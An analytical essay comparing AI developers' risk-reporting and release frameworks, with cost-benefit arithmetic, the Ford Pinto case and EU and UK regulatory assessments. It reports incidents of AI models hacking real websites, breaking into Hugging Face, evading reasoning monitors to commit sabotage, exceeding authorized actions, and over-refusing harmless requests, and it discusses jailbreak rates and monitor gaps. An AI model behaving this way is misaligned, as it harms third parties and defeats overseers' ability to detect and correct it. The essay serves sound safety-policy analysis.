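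Anthropic also uses "absolute" in an unusual way, to mean the risk that the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to its own. Suppose Anthropic and four rivals sell comparable systems, and Anthropic's add 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of a catastrophe. The absolute risk in Anthropic's sense would be 5 in 100,000, because it assumes all five are equally careful. If weaker safeguards make each rival ten times as dangerous, the real total is 41 in 100,000. The absolute rating could therefore stay low while the industry became much more dangerous. The policy's trigger for a fuller benefits analysis also refers to "AI systems such as ours", so it is unclear whether the danger from careless rivals would count.

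### Benefits in February

The discussion of benefits takes up about four pages. Anthropic counts only benefits beyond what the industry would provide without it, and these are of three kinds.

The most familiar kind of benefit comes from good uses of AI that Anthropic makes a special effort to support. The company gives nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75%, and it reports that more than 10,000 scientists had used its connectors to scientific literature and similar tools in the previous 28 days.

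Anthropic also claims to make safety practices cheaper and more practical, so that other developers adopt them and lawmakers see them as realistic. Its examples include published methods for checking how models behave and for blocking attempts to get around safeguards. It argues that only a company at the frontier can do this well, because anyone else "would simply be theorizing".

The last kind is information. The company publishes what its models can do, studies AI's effects on jobs, and advises governments. It says it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and analyzed the pros and cons of an earlier bill. It believes running some of the world's most capable models gives it credibility on these subjects that it would otherwise lack.

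The discounts and the count of scientists are among the few figures in these pages, and they measure effort and use. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much faster the scientists worked or what they discovered. Two of the three kinds of benefit are reductions in risk, achieved through the company's influence on others, and they have no unit. The gains of ordinary paying customers hardly appear, presumably because a competitor could supply most of them. This is consistent, since a company that says its rivals would create the danger anyway should accept that they would also provide most of the benefits. Anthropic also names its alternative, which is to stop being a frontier company and lose the opportunities that come with that position. The British minister who approved two reactor designs never compared them with an alternative this specific.

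Anthropic concludes that "our continued AI development and deployment to date pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do these things. It adds that the benefits section may become "more load-bearing" if risks rise. The February determination therefore depends mainly on the low risk, and almost any benefit would have been enough.

The company mentions one complication, which it calls acceleration. Its powerful models may help other developers build their own sooner. They can train on its models' outputs in violation of its terms, learn from leaks, or attract investors once Anthropic has shown that a product sells. Faster progress would leave less time to study the risks and write laws. Anthropic also lists ways acceleration might reduce danger, such as keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian governments. The company says it isn't obvious whether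 acceleration is good or bad on balance.

In the five-developer example, Anthropic's influence on its rivals matters more than the risk from its own models, which is 1 in 100,000. The four rivals together create a risk of 40 in 100,000. If Anthropic's presence makes each of them 10% more dangerous, their total rises to 44, and Anthropic's presence adds 5 in 100,000 instead of 1. If its good example makes each rival 10% safer, their total falls to 36, and the overall risk is 3 in 100,000 lower than it would be without Anthropic. Most of the February report concerns the risk from Anthropic's own models, but whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on these two influences, which nobody has measured. Anthropic repeats the caveat about acceleration beside its formal determination but omits it from the same conclusion in the executive summary, which more people will read.

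### From "very low" to "low"

In an April risk update for a new model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Its next full report, published on August 14, is 186 pages long and covers the period up to July 15.

The change that drew the most attention was in misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised this risk from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models had open internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation where they should have had none, and they hacked real websites on three occasions.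 He writes that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later broadened to misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible, for both kinds of weapon |
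| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | As above |

Anthropic also revised one of its February ratings for weapons from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months the company processed 133 million exchanges with outside contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed this lapse at the same time as the revised rating. The February rating dates from those eleven months, when readers could not have known about the lapse and Anthropic apparently did not know either.

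Anthropic now rates all four threats "low", so the ratings no longer distinguish them. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". He would have chosen "medium", and without a definition nobody can show that he or the company is wrong.

### A formula with words in it

For misalignment, the August report contains something close to the inequality that decision-makers would need. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, another LessWrong post, notes that Anthropic formalized this threat much more than the other two it covers. It defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behavior after safeguards. It then splits the total into three parts: misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each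 part,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction that safeguards fail to stop

If a hidden, situation-dependent flaw has a 5% chance of existing, would cause 10,000 deaths on average, and gets past the safeguards 20% of the time, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10,000 × 0.2, or 100 deaths. Anthropic describes these terms in words instead. It considers severe, widespread misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from it and "likely" to limit the harm from other kinds of severe misalignment. Readers have to choose their own numbers before they can multiply these terms. If "somewhat likely" means 60% and "likely" means 80%, the share of harm that gets through is twice as large for widespread misalignment as for the other kinds, but a reader who takes them as 70% and 75% would see little difference.

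Verbal ratings also make the final step hard to follow. Anthropic concludes that its claims support a rating of "very low", then chooses "low" out of caution because it has become less certain. But one of those claims is that the risk from deliberately introduced misalignment is "low". Mowshowitz observes that a total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the claims could never have supported an overall rating of "very low". Adding up numerical estimates would have revealed the mismatch.

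### The threat that did get numbers

Anthropic gave probabilities for novel biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that any one threat actor tries to develop a weapon much worse than Covid-19 at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. It described estimates for the whole chain as ranging from 1 in 50 per decade down to 1 in 20,000.

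Multiplying the top figures gives 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 1 in 500, and multiplying the bottom ones gives 1 in 200,000. Both are a tenth of the estimates for the whole chain, which would fit an assumption of about ten threat actors. Mowshowitz asks how many such actors there are. He also thinks several of the ranges are too low, since nations have often tried to build such weapons, and that it is unwise to treat 1 in 50 as the ceiling when the threat is so poorly understood.

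He can make these objections because the figures are explicit. A reader can also use them to estimate the expected loss in dollars. Anthropic wrote that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If the expected damage is $200 billion a year, the event itself would cost $20 trillion. Anthropic expects a novel weapon to do at least ten times as much damage. If it does $200 trillion, a 1 in 50 chance per decade, or about 0.2% a year, gives an expected loss of $400 billion a year. A 1 in 20,000 chance per decade gives $1 billion a year.

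If AI systems raised the chance of such an attack by a tenth, the implied minimum benefit would be between $100 million and $40 billion a year. Discounts for nonprofits might be worth the lower sum, but they could not be worth the higher one. To reach the higher sum, Anthropic would have to rely on its influence over other developers or on the ordinary value of its products, which it mostly left out in February. Anthropic gives no figure for how much Claude raises the chance, only the word "low".

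Anthropic described the benefits in August much as it had before, but the list was longer and focused more on its own conduct. Mowshowitz's summary includes the delay in releasing Mythos Preview, the company's refusal to let its models be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons in ways that crossed its red lines, and its support for state AI laws. It also includes robust safeguards, work on the models' character, and the publication of risk reports. Some of these make Anthropic's own models less dangerous and have already lowered the risk ratings. Counting them as benefits too gives the company credit twice, unless the benefit is that others follow its example.

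Anthropic concluded, as it had in February, that its development passes the cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz responds that the company "would think that" because it can't be objective, though he can see both sides. His account of the report doesn't mention any level of risk that would change Anthropic's conclusion.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, examined one section of the February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. From this it inferred a very low risk that the model, or any weaker one, would automate any kind of research. But the model had already reached the top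 of most of Anthropic's tests for such abilities, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees.

METR criticized the argument, but the rating could still have been right. The policy did not require Anthropic to accept such scrutiny. It requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that an outsider could not judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review, but according to Mowshowitz it did not do so in August.

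By then Anthropic had firmer evidence than a survey, from a new test called CoBench in which a model tries to find the cause of real problems that the company's engineers once solved. Its most capable internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. This answers part of METR's complaint, whether or not METR prompted it. When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1, it said METR's tests of that model were consistent with a low risk from automated research. The 85% threshold applies to capability rather than risk.

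Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, found a different sort of gap in the April update. Anthropic had discussed the possibility that misaligned behavior might spread from one running copy of a model to others. Redwood's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* largely agrees with that discussion but finds no sign of it in the later sections that assess the overall risk. Adding a term to a numerical sum changes the total by a visible amount, but an overall risk described in words can stay the same when a new danger is added, so readers can't tell whether the danger was too small to matter or was forgotten.

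### Whether publishing changed a decision

Between February and August, Anthropic raised its ratings for three kinds of risk, but its risk-benefit determination stayed the same. The benefits may have been far above the break-even point all along, they may have grown, or the determination may not have depended on the ratings. An outsider can't tell which from the reports, because they don't quantify the benefits.

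The timing weakens the link further, because the February determination mostly justifies decisions Anthropic has already made. It covers development and deployment "to date", and Anthropic releases new models between reports. However, the policy requires a separate analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already assessed.

Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, and it began using the model internally in areas with better controls. Both are real precautions, but Axios reports that the company is not slowing development broadly, and Mowshowitz thinks Model 2 may simply be too specialized for internal work to make a good product. Nothing connects the release decision to the benefits section.

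Anthropic has also changed its capability thresholds. In May, it narrowed the threshold for novel weapons from models that could significantly help expert-backed teams to models that can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists. In July, it decided that its threshold for automated research would not count as crossed if AI tools were speeding up the work but overall progress stayed steady. It explained that steady progress gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. Anthropic logged both changes publicly. Mowshowitz accepts that rules sometimes need loosening but argues that the bar for loosening them should be much higher, especially when a release is pending.

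### Why words, and what they can disclose

Anthropic uses words rather than numbers mainly because so little is known about the risks. Its policy says the company can't yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold, so it asks for strong arguments instead. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. In February it wrote that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and at other times reasons informally. In August it said its staff did not agree on how likely the dangers of automated research were, a disagreement that a single figure would have concealed.

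There is a good case that honest prose discloses more than a weak number. If Anthropic had printed only "1 in 10,000", readers would not have learned about the contractors' unfiltered exchanges. They also would not have learned that training had accidentally exposed the models' written reasoning to the process that rewards them, in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and Anthropic relies on reading that reasoning to catch misbehavior. Mowshowitz, who began as a skeptic of the risk reports, says he was wrong and that Anthropic revealed a lot of alarming information it had no obligation to share.

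Some of this detail lets outsiders do their own calculations. One of the company's automatic monitors reads a quarter of the exchanges in which a model using common coding tools might do something consequential. If that quarter is chosen at random, the monitor has a 25% chance of reading a single instance of misbehavior and a 94% chance of reading at least one of ten. But a second filter, which removes false alarms, discarded most of the genuine alarms in two cases. If it kept 40% of them, the 94% would fall to 65%. A second monitor reads more of the traffic, so the true figure should be higher. Critics can dispute this estimate, which they could not do if the report gave only a rating of "low".

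None of this prevents Anthropic from giving numbers. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the risk reports "quantify risk" across its models. In February it called the threat from novel weapons "inherently uncertain," but in August it published ranges for that threat. If it can give ranges for the hardest case, uncertainty alone doesn't explain why it gives only words for other threats. Even defining those words would help. If "very low" meant less than 1 in 100,000 a year and "low" meant less than 1 in 1,000, readers would know that the August change could mean anything from a tiny increase to one of a hundredfold or more, and they could ask Anthropic which it was.

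## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI weigh benefits in release decisions

Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI base their release rules mainly on the narrower question of whether safeguards have made a model safe enough.

### What permits a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for it. A model reaches the High level when it could significantly increase an existing danger, and the Critical level when it could create an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk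 of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

OpenAI's framework doesn't define how small a risk is sufficiently small. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges this on four grounds: the model's capabilities, the ways it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. Benefits are not among them. The chief executive or their delegate then makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", and the board of directors can reverse it. The framework doesn't explain how to weigh benefits against the residual risk. But OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so readers might expect that reasoning to mention benefits if they were decisive.

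OpenAI also says it may loosen its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise. Anthropic has to set out the benefits in detail when it relies heavily on a similar argument, but OpenAI does not.

The rules described here for the other three companies date from 2025, and developers often revise such rules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. An internal governance body must find it adequate before general release. Announcing the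 first version in 2024, Google wrote that it aimed to weigh the overall benefits and risks. The framework also applies cost-benefit reasoning to the safeguards themselves. Some benefit society much less if only one company adopts them, so Google's own adoption may depend on what the rest of the industry does.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) identifies specific catastrophes and then the abilities that would cause them. If a model would uniquely enable one of these catastrophes and Meta can't prevent it, Meta stops development. If the model would only bring an attacker significantly closer, Meta keeps it in-house. Otherwise a leadership team may approve it for release after reviewing the remaining risk. Meta wrote at the time that the reason to develop advanced AI was its potential benefit to society. That is a reason to build models in general, but it doesn't quantify a particular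 model's benefit so that it can be weighed against the risk.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) gives the most definite figures. To limit misuse, xAI required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", such as requests for help with biological weapons. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, it required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Its main misuse concern was an attack that would kill more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The 1 in 20 limit applies to how often a model answers restricted queries in a test, so it does not state what probability of such an attack xAI would accept.

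### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its rule to a much more dangerous model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

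OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, gives some of the evidence. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. In tests by Irregular, an outside laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the evidence for the Critical rating came largely from OpenAI's own experts.

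OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework for the model, although in April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical cyber model until it has specified Critical-level safeguards. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. But the September announcement still linked to OpenAI's April 2025 page, and the safety posts that OpenAI listed between 7 October and 9 November include no new version. A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and Europe, but OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

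OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August while it set stricter requirements. So in practice, it specified Critical safeguards before the release. But its published framework describes only High safeguards in detail, and nobody outside the company could check Astra against a standard OpenAI had fixed in advance.

OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which repeats the wording of the rule. It restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told Astra to evade the systems that read its written reasoning, it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught.

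OpenAI wrote a few general sentences about benefits, none of them specific to Astra. It described helping defenders find and fix flaws as a central part of its approach, and said it wanted the benefits of AI to be widely accessible. It gave more detail about inconvenience, warning that the new checks could slow or stop legitimate work. At the end of November, it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI was already speeding up science, enabling new businesses, helping to find treatments and strengthening national security.

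### What the percentages measure

The announcements contain many numbers, nearly all of them about how Astra behaves in tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also tested whether the models, when given very hard hacking tasks, would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

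A refusal rate measures single attempts, but an attacker can try again. If attempts succeeded independently, someone who tried eight different jailbreaks on Astra, each with an 8.5% chance of working, would have a 51% chance that at least one succeeded. Two attempts on Sol would give a 65% chance. For a model exactly at xAI's limit of 1 in 20, about 14 attempts would give about a 50% chance.

The calculation exaggerates the danger in some ways. OpenAI's attacks were deliberately difficult, similar attempts tend to fail together, and separate filters may block an answer that the model was willing to give. One answer is also rarely enough to cause a catastrophe. But the calculation also understates the danger, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure. Without estimates of these effects, the rise from 59% to 91.5% shows that Astra is harder to misuse in one respect, but not whether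 the risk of severe harm went up or down, because Astra is also much better at hacking.

The result of zero is also less reassuring than it looks. Finding no attacks in 100 tests would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, by the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory accidents. OpenAI did not state the number of tests in its 1 September post. On 9 September it added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

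At least one test result bears on benefits. The share of harmless biology requests that the model wrongly refused rose from 1.1% for Sol to 2.2% for Astra, a small measured downside of caution. If OpenAI knew what those requests were worth to the people who made them, it could count the refusals as a forgone benefit in the sense that American regulators use.

### What an outsider would need

OpenAI had at least three options: keep Astra internal, release it with restricted hacking abilities, or release it in full. The table lists what is needed to compare them and what OpenAI provided, according to the September post and the launch-day overview unless another source is named.

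| Needed | Published |
|---|---|
| Chance of severe cyber harm after release | The words "sufficiently minimize", and test results |
| Size of the harm | A general definition in the framework; three scenarios in the system card |
| Chance of the same harm without the release | Nothing |
| Advantage of Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary users | General words |
| Value of the restricted cyber features | Their use to defenders, in words |
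| Cost of the safeguards | Delays and interruptions in words; about 20% computing overhead for new monitoring, according to Constantin |

The three scenarios are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". OpenAI's framework also requires an internal Safeguards Report with an assessment of the remaining risk. The system card includes a summary of that report, without details that might help attackers. OpenAI's advisory group and leadership relied on the full report when they judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's rules don't require a similar report on benefits.

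If the severe harm is a $200 billion loss, an added chance of 1 in 1,000 a year means an expected loss of $200 million a year, which the benefits of a popular product could easily justify. An added chance of 1 in 20 means an expected loss of $10 billion a year, and OpenAI would have to argue that the benefits justify it. Its announcements don't give enough information to tell where Astra falls between these figures.

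The restriction on hacking tools is more informative than the release, because withholding a feature implies a maximum for its benefit, while releasing a model implies only a minimum. Suppose the restricted Astra is worth $20 billion a year and adds a 0.1% chance of the $200 billion loss. Opening the hacking tools to everyone would add $3 billion in benefits but raise the chance to 3%, increasing the expected loss by $5.8 billion. Full release would have a net gain of $17 billion, which is better than no release but less than the restricted version's $19.8 billion. If OpenAI was weighing benefits against risks, it judged that opening the tools would add less benefit than risk. An outsider with a good estimate of what defenders lost from the restriction could use it as a rough minimum for the added risk OpenAI saw.

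The same reasoning applies to the monitoring cost. If the extra computing costs $1 billion a year, another invented figure, and its only purpose is to prevent a $200 billion loss, it is worth paying for only if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by at least half a percentage point. OpenAI may have had other reasons to pay for it, such as protecting its reputation after the Hugging Face break-in. Still, the cost of safety is the only part of the tradeoff that anyone has expressed as a number.

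### The model OpenAI held back

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

One approval and one refusal could in principle reveal a company's risk limit, since it must lie between the risks of the two models. Travis and his colleagues found the cutoffs of American cancer regulators this way, but they had risk estimates for 132 decisions. The two Astra models have only test results, which are of different kinds. OpenAI may also have been willing to accept GPT-6.1's risk for a bigger improvement, but considered the gain over a model already on sale too small to justify a release. The only stated reason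 was safety, which fits a rule that does not mention benefits.

The decision does show that the rule, or the judgment behind it, can stop a valuable product. OpenAI wrote that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", though it gave no amount. In the same essay, it said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. Taken literally, this means that no benefit could justify losing human control. OpenAI did not say how small the chance of that loss would have to be, and the shared standards it proposed are again capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also called for structured safety documentation before further frontier training runs and said the company was working on a framework to codify this.

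### Why a company may not write both sides down

The companies are silent partly because benefits are hard to measure and because figures about expected sales or the strength of safeguards would interest competitors and attackers. Lawyers have another reason for caution, which they usually illustrate with the Ford Pinto.

The Ford Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. In 1973 two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, wrote a memo that compared the cost of preventing fuel fires with the value of the lives saved. *Mother Jones* magazine made the memo notorious in 1977 by presenting it as proof that Ford had calculated it was cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn.

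| | Ford's estimate |
|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 × $200,000 = $36 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 × $67,000 = $12.1 million |
| Vehicles saved | 2,100 × $700 = $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137 million |

The memo concerned a federal proposal on fuel leaks when cars roll over, not the Pinto's tank, and it counted every car and light truck sold in the country, including those of Ford's competitors. Ford wrote it for the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, about three years after the Pinto went on sale. The $200,000 came from the regulator's estimates. Gary Schwartz set out much of this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He also noted that the jury in the best-known Pinto lawsuit, which ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages in 1978, never saw the memo,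 because the judge had excluded it. The judge later cut the award to $3.5 million. The jury did hear that Ford had known of cheap fixes for the tank and put them off to save money, so the myth is more about the memo than about Ford's conduct.

Ford's memo is a better disclosure than anything in OpenAI's announcements. It lets anyone see that the rule fails the cost-benefit test because of the price put on a life, and would pass if that price were above about $690,000. The $13 million used in earlier examples is worth roughly $1.8 million in 1973 prices, which would raise the benefits to about $340 million. Some of Ford's critics made this argument, but most people were angry that Ford had put a price on a life at all.

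The economist Kip Viscusi tested that reaction in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). Almost 500 adults eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had left a dangerous flaw in its cars because the repair cost too much. In only some versions, the company had formally compared the repair cost with the lives it would save. Participants who read those versions tended to punish the company more severely. When the company placed a higher value on each life, they tended to give larger awards, apparently because they used its figure as a starting point and went up from there. A company that valued lives as a careful regulator would could therefore be punished more severely than one that made no comparison.

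The participants read short summaries on their own, while real jurors hear weeks of evidence and argue with each other. In 2008 the Supreme Court declined to rely on some mock-jury research, including a book Viscusi co-wrote, because Exxon had paid for part of the research while facing a large punitive award. But companies behave as though the finding were true. In 2014 American regulators published a General Motors training presentation that advised employees to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports.

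AI developers now have similar reasons to worry. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general accused the company of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. A document in which OpenAI compared the expected deaths from Astra with its expected benefits would help the state's lawyers, even if the comparison were honest and releasing Astra were the right decision.

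### Whether a duty to disclose would help

If the law required every developer to publish a comparison of benefits and expected deaths, a company that did so might no longer look unusually cold, and one that published nothing would look suspicious. OpenAI has complained that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. That complaint also supports a legal duty, which would put the same burden on every developer.

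However, the Pinto memo complicates this argument. Ford gave it to a regulator as part of an official process and used the regulator's dollar value for a life, and the public still took it as evidence of callousness. The EPA's "senior discount" provoked a similar reaction, although the agency was expected to publish its analysis. Viscusi's experiment can't settle the matter, because he didn't tell any of his jurors that the law had required the company to make the comparison.

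Viscusi later proposed a different remedy, in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015). Companies would value lives at the much higher figures that regulators use, and in return the law would protect their risk analyses in court. For AI developers, this would remove the main legal reason for silence, but it would also protect a developer that had chosen a convenient probability, unless somebody independent could check it. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and ITPro reports that assessors may get access to unreleased models, training data and internal discussions. They are assigned to examine how models behave and whether safeguards would catch bad behavior, so they could test part of a risk estimate, but nobody has been asked to check the benefits.

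## What governments disclose when they write AI rules

Only governments could impose a legal duty to publish both the benefits and the risks of AI deployment, and they already publish comparisons of costs and benefits when they propose rules. The European Commission did this in 2021 for the law that became the EU's AI Act, and the British government did it in 2023 for its own plans to regulate AI. Neither estimated how likely an AI catastrophe is.

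### The European Commission's assessment

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compares five options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. The Commission preferred mandatory requirements for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

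To estimate the cost of the rules, the officials assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements on data, documentation and information for users would add about €10,000, or €6,000 to €7,000 after subtracting what companies would spend anyway. The officials rounded this up to 4% to 5% of the development cost. They applied that share to the highest forecast of European AI investment in 2025, €65 billion, and got about €3 billion. They expected only 5% to 15% of systems to count as high-risk, so their final estimate was €100 million to €500 million, plus about €100 million for checking compliance.

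The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives the costs in euros but describes the benefits only in words. The Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), from the body that reviews draft assessments, reproduces the draft's table of benefits. Beside "Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" the officials wrote "Not quantifiable", which they defined as impossible to calculate. They thought the gains from trust and faster adoption could in theory be calculated, given far more data or a great many assumptions. They compared the options using plus signs, from "+" for partially better than doing nothing to "+++" for much better. A footnote in the full assessment cites a European Parliament study estimating that a common EU framework would add €294.9 billion to output by 2030, but the officials didn't use that figure in the comparison.

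The board rejected the first draft. It wanted a clearer account of the options, a firm reason for each of the four practices the law would ban, and a better idea of whether the costs would keep small companies out of the market. It approved the second draft but still asked where the cost figures came from. It did not ask at either stage for an estimate of the harm the law would prevent.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that the law would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), a research institute that had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the claim was wrong. The think tank had apparently multiplied an upper estimate of compliance costs, 17%, by all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The highest forecast in the Commission's assessment comes to €182 billion over those years, and 17% of that is €31 billion. But the 17% didn't account for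 precautions companies already take, and most AI systems wouldn't be high-risk. If 5% to 15% of them were, the same calculation would give €1.5 billion to €4.6 billion. Outsiders could have this argument because the Commission had published its cost estimate, but it gave no figure for avoided harm that they could dispute in the same way.

The European Commission was unusually candid about forgone benefits in one passage. It imagined recruitment software that would be profitable only if its maker didn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. The choice "implicit in the regulation", it wrote, would be that the right to equal treatment prevails over the lost economic activity. It thought such cases very unlikely, because few companies would give up a fifth of the world market. The passage identifies what society would lose, what it would gain and which matters more, without any numbers.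 That seems a reasonable way to disclose a decision about a basic right, since most people don't think a company's economic benefits should override one. It would be less useful for a small chance of a catastrophe, where the decision depends on how small the chance is.

### The British assessment

The British government expressed more of its comparison in money. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compares three options with doing nothing, using figures that cover ten years.

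| Option | Costs | Benefits in money | Reduction in AI harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators follow voluntary principles | £203.4 million | £35.9 million | Low |
| Existing regulators must consider the principles (preferred) | £387.0 million | £35.9 million | Medium |
| New AI regulator with mandatory rules | £7,566.7 million | £56.7 million | High |

The preferred option loses £351 million on these figures. The £35.9 million in benefits is all extra profit for AI companies, because officials expected regulation to make people trust AI more and buy more of it. Experts they consulted estimated that the option would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The officials multiplied this by 40%, the share of consumers' worries that AI rules could address, and by 0.12, a measure of how perceived risk affects people's intention to buy, taken from research on online shopping.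 Multiplying the result by AI revenues of £11.2 billion and a 10% profit margin gives £2.7 million in extra profit for 2023.

The officials also put a figure on some forgone benefits. They expected regulators to ban a few systems, which would cost their makers £48 million in profit under the preferred option and £484 million under the strictest one. In a supporting study, *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, Frontier Economics estimated that a central regulator could cost Britain £3 billion more in AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 than changes to existing rules would. These figures all measure losses to companies. The officials described consumers' losses, such as a useful financial product caught by a broad ban, only in words.

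They explained that AI harms are too varied, and too often non-financial, to price. But many of their cost figures were weak too. They rated their confidence in each assumption and wrote "No evidence to support this estimate" beside several of the most important, including the share of companies that would take any action. They left the harms out of the total for lack of evidence but included costs that had the same problem. Hubbell and Krupnick complained of a similar double standard at the EPA.

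The officials gave a rough figure for one harm, workplace discrimination. A 2018 study had put its cost in Britain at £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be £127 million, which the officials gave as roughly £100 million. They couldn't say whether this was a yearly amount, because the study was no longer online, and they left it out of the totals. The preferred option's average net cost is about £40 million a year. A yearly benefit of £100 million would cover that cost more than twice over, but £100 million spread over ten years would cover only a quarter of it.

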